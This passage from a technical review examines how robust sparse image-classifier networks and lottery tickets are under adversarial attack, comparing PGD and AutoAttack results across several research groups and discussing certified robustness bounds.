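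Liu and colleagues' binary tickets avoid this problem because their final normalization layer rescales the scores. Liu and colleagues also tested the tickets with AutoAttack, which includes a 100-step attack on a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores, and a Square Attack with 5,000 queries per image. Inflated scores are therefore unlikely to explain the tickets' robustness.

### Two independent tests of robust scratch tickets

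Liu and colleagues ran Fu and colleagues' published code at 99% sparsity and tested the tickets with AutoAttack. The table shows ResNet-34's robust accuracy in per cent.

| | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | CIFAR-100, ε = 4 | ImageNet100, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, adversarially trained | 43.26 | 36.63 | 53.92 |
| RST | 34.95 | 21.96 | 17.54 |
| RST with a final normalization layer | 37.23 | 23.14 | 15.36 |

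The ticket without the extra layer keeps 81% of the dense network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, 60% on CIFAR-100 and 33% on ImageNet100. These large losses do not contradict Fu and colleagues, who claimed results comparable to the dense network only when 5% to 40% of the weights remain. At 99% sparsity, keeping the same share of weights in every layer leaves small layers with too few. Liu and colleagues also write that they cut the search from 160 epochs to 100, although this may apply only to ImageNet100.

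The CIFAR-10 result is good evidence against gradient masking as the main source of robustness. The attacks in *Obfuscated Gradients* broke seven defences that relied on masked gradients, leaving six of them with no more than 9% accuracy. An RST with 1% of its weights still classifies about a third of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under AutoAttack, as measured by a different research group.

The results in Piras and colleagues' benchmark are much worse. The next table compares the three groups' AutoAttack results for ResNet-18 tickets on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, as robust accuracy in per cent.

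| Tested by | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | 45.30 | 45.75 | – |
| Liu and colleagues | – | – | 31.98 |
| Piras and colleagues | 14.31 | 16.76 | 15.16 |

The two groups must have tested very different tickets, so the gap of about 30 points in the last row does not by itself show that Fu and colleagues overestimated robustness. Piras and colleagues' tickets also had low natural accuracy, at 60.92%, 56.93% and 48.90% respectively. At 95% sparsity, it was almost 18 points below that of Fu and colleagues' ticket. A stronger attack cannot explain this difference, because it does not change accuracy on clean images. Piras and colleagues say that they fell about 15 points short of reproducing the published results on CIFAR-10, and they invite researchers to submit the original networks.

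The search worked better for them on SVHN, the house-number dataset. With VGG-16 at 99% sparsity, the RST had 88.42% natural and 41.25% robust accuracy. HYDRA had 80.85% and 40.30%, and Flying Bird had 90.03% and 48.80%, although both methods train their weights. The untrained subnetwork was therefore competitive with HYDRA, an established pruning method, under the same attack. The low CIFAR-10 figures are evidence that the search is hard to reproduce, which is a weakness, but they provide little evidence about whether PGD-20 had overestimated the robustness of the original tickets.

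According to the same benchmark, only nine of 26 robust pruning methods were evaluated with AutoAttack in their original papers. It lists RSTs among those that were not, although Fu and colleagues report AutoAttack results in their appendix.

### Pruned networks with trained weights

Most of the other results for sparse robust networks were measured with PGD, and re-evaluations show how far such figures can fall. In *Samples on Thin Ice*, Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2023) tested three pruning methods on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with an extended version of AutoAttack. One of the three, ADMM, is Ye and colleagues' method, which prunes during adversarial training. The reported robust accuracies in the table come from the original papers or from the output of their code. The drops are recalculated from the accuracies because the published column of drops contains two errors.

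| Method and network | Sparsity | Natural accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, reported (%) | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATMC, ResNet-34 | 90% | 85.60 | 43.78 | 38.20 | 5.58 |
| ATMC, ResNet-34 | 95% | 84.90 | 43.24 | 36.30 | 6.94 |
| ATMC, ResNet-18 | 90% | 84.90 | 41.83 | 36.90 | 4.93 |
| ATMC, ResNet-18 | 95% | 84.60 | 42.75 | 35.70 | 7.05 |
| ADMM, ResNet-18 | 90% | 81.30 | 43.37 | 44.07 | −0.70 |
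| ADMM, ResNet-18 | 95% | 80.30 | 44.17 | 43.00 | 1.17 |
| ADMM, VGG-16 | 90% | 76.10 | 43.56 | 40.50 | 3.06 |
| ADMM, VGG-16 | 95% | 73.20 | 43.96 | 38.20 | 5.76 |
| HYDRA, WideResNet-28-4 | 90% | 84.60 | 55.20 | 52.80 | 2.40 |
| HYDRA, WideResNet-28-4 | 95% | 84.10 | 54.20 | 50.90 | 3.30 |
| HYDRA, VGG-16 | 90% | 81.50 | 49.50 | 46.70 | 2.80 |
| HYDRA, VGG-16 | 95% | 79.30 | 48.70 | 45.10 | 3.60 |

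The paper lists a drop of 2.23 points for ATMC's ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity and calls this ATMC's smallest, but the drop from 41.83 to 36.90 is 4.93 points. For ADMM's VGG-16 at 90%, it lists 3.60 instead of 3.06. With both figures corrected, the average drop is 3.8 points, and ATMC loses at least 4.9 points in every case.

Testing on 1,000 images adds an uncertainty of about 1.5 points to each figure, which can explain the one network that appears to have gained. It is less likely to explain why the drop is larger at 95% sparsity than at 90% in all six networks. PGD may therefore overestimate robustness more as networks get sparser, which would matter for tickets that keep very few weights. A test on all 10,000 images, with the same PGD settings throughout, could confirm this.

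Piras and colleagues also examined which images a network gets wrong after pruning. They used the Fast Minimum-Norm attack to measure how far each image was from the dense network's decision boundary. For HYDRA's VGG-16 at 90% sparsity, pruning caused new errors on 3.6% of the test images and corrected errors on 1.4%. In 95% of pairs of one newly misclassified image and one that both networks classified correctly, the newly misclassified image was closer to the boundary. This fits the margin argument for copies of a trained network, since a small change in the class scores can change the predicted class only for images with a small margin.

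### Which tickets the 2024 benchmark tested

The 2024 benchmark tested three methods that its survey classifies as lottery tickets: RSTs, Robust Bird and the shortened pruning procedure of Li and colleagues. It did not test the tickets of Cosentino and colleagues or Wang and colleagues, or the adversarial winning tickets of Shi and colleagues. The published robust accuracies for those tickets still come from weaker attacks such as PGD.

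The next table gives natural accuracy and then robust accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8, both in per cent on CIFAR-10. It includes Flying Bird and HARP for comparison.

| Network and sparsity | Li and colleagues | Robust Bird | RST | Flying Bird | HARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 90% | 77.39 / 41.31 | 78.16 / 43.35 | 60.92 / 14.31 | 80.69 / 46.49 | 83.38 / 45.40 |
| ResNet-18, 95% | 73.54 / 39.29 | 79.27 / 44.60 | 56.93 / 16.76 | 77.42 / 46.10 | 83.38 / 45.69 |
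| ResNet-18, 99% | 59.42 / 31.37 | 69.36 / 37.08 | 48.90 / 15.16 | 75.40 / 42.02 | 83.11 / 45.50 |
| VGG-16, 90% | 75.66 / 39.26 | 73.95 / 41.62 | 75.81 / 26.99 | 76.72 / 43.95 | 80.70 / 42.83 |
| VGG-16, 95% | 69.27 / 38.27 | 76.16 / 41.80 | 71.45 / 23.94 | 75.22 / 44.47 | 80.26 / 41.21 |
| VGG-16, 99% | 58.49 / 31.24 | 67.94 / 37.46 | 64.16 / 14.80 | 72.49 / 40.49 | 79.42 / 42.02 |

Robust Bird's ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity had 49.09% robust accuracy under PGD-20 in the original paper, 5.7 points more than here. Its natural accuracy is almost the same in both tests, so most of the difference probably comes from the attack. Flying Bird loses 4.5 points at the same sparsity. Dense adversarially trained networks also lose several points when researchers replace PGD-20 with AutoAttack, so these drops don't particularly suggest gradient masking. The trained tickets remain robust, but slightly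 less so than their papers report.

High sparsity hurts tickets more than it hurts HARP, the best alternative. When sparsity rises from 90% to 99%, the ResNet-18 tickets of Li and colleagues lose 18 points of natural accuracy and 10 points of robust accuracy, while HARP loses almost nothing. Piras and colleagues attribute the success of HARP and Flying Bird to how these methods optimize the share of weights kept in each layer.

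A simple experiment supports this explanation. They pruned networks by weight magnitude, using the LAMP formula to set the share of weights kept in each layer. For ResNet-18 at 99% sparsity, this raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 30.04% to 36.98%, close to Robust Bird's 37.08%. The LAMP version of ResNet-18 was also more robust than the ticket of Li and colleagues at every sparsity tested. The paper does not give natural accuracies for this experiment. The results suggest that anyone who claims a ticket search finds especially robust connections should compare it with magnitude pruning that uses well-chosen layer shares.

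### RobustBench and certified robustness

All of these networks are far behind the strongest defended models. By 2024, the leading CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench had natural accuracies of about 93% and robust accuracies above 70% under AutoAttack at ε = 8. The best RST that Fu and colleagues report, a WideResNet-32 ticket with 30% of its weights, has 48.91% robust accuracy. The leading entries use much larger networks and many additional training images, so the comparison does not show that sparsity causes the 20-point gap. The dense baselines in the ticket papers are also modest by comparison. Finding out whether tickets can match the leading entries would require a mask search with the same training data.

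AutoAttack results are only upper bounds on robust accuracy. Certification would give a lower bound by proving that no allowed perturbation changes the label. One way to prove this is to track the largest possible change through the network layer by layer. If a neuron sums k inputs with weights of ±1, and each input can change by at most r, its output can change by at most kr. Normalization then divides the signal by roughly √k if the inputs are close to independent, so the bound grows by a factor of about √k per layer.

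Sparsity should tighten the bound. In a dense 3 × 3 convolution with 128 input channels, k is 1,152 and the factor is about 34. At 99% sparsity, k averages 11.5 and the factor is about 3.4. Over five layers, the bound grows about 45 million times in the dense network and 450 times in the sparse one. Even at 450 times, the bound is too loose to prove anything useful about a perturbation of 3% of the pixel range, and ResNet-34 has many more layers. A certified ticket would probably need a shallow network, or a search that keeps the bound small while choosing the mask.

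Randomized smoothing avoids this growth by classifying many noisy copies of an image and taking a majority vote. It works on any classifier, including a ticket, and certifies a Euclidean distance within which the label cannot change. To cover every perturbation allowed at ε = 8 on CIFAR-10, that distance must be at least 1.74. Fu and colleagues mention randomized smoothing as a certified defence, but they evaluate their tickets only with attacks.
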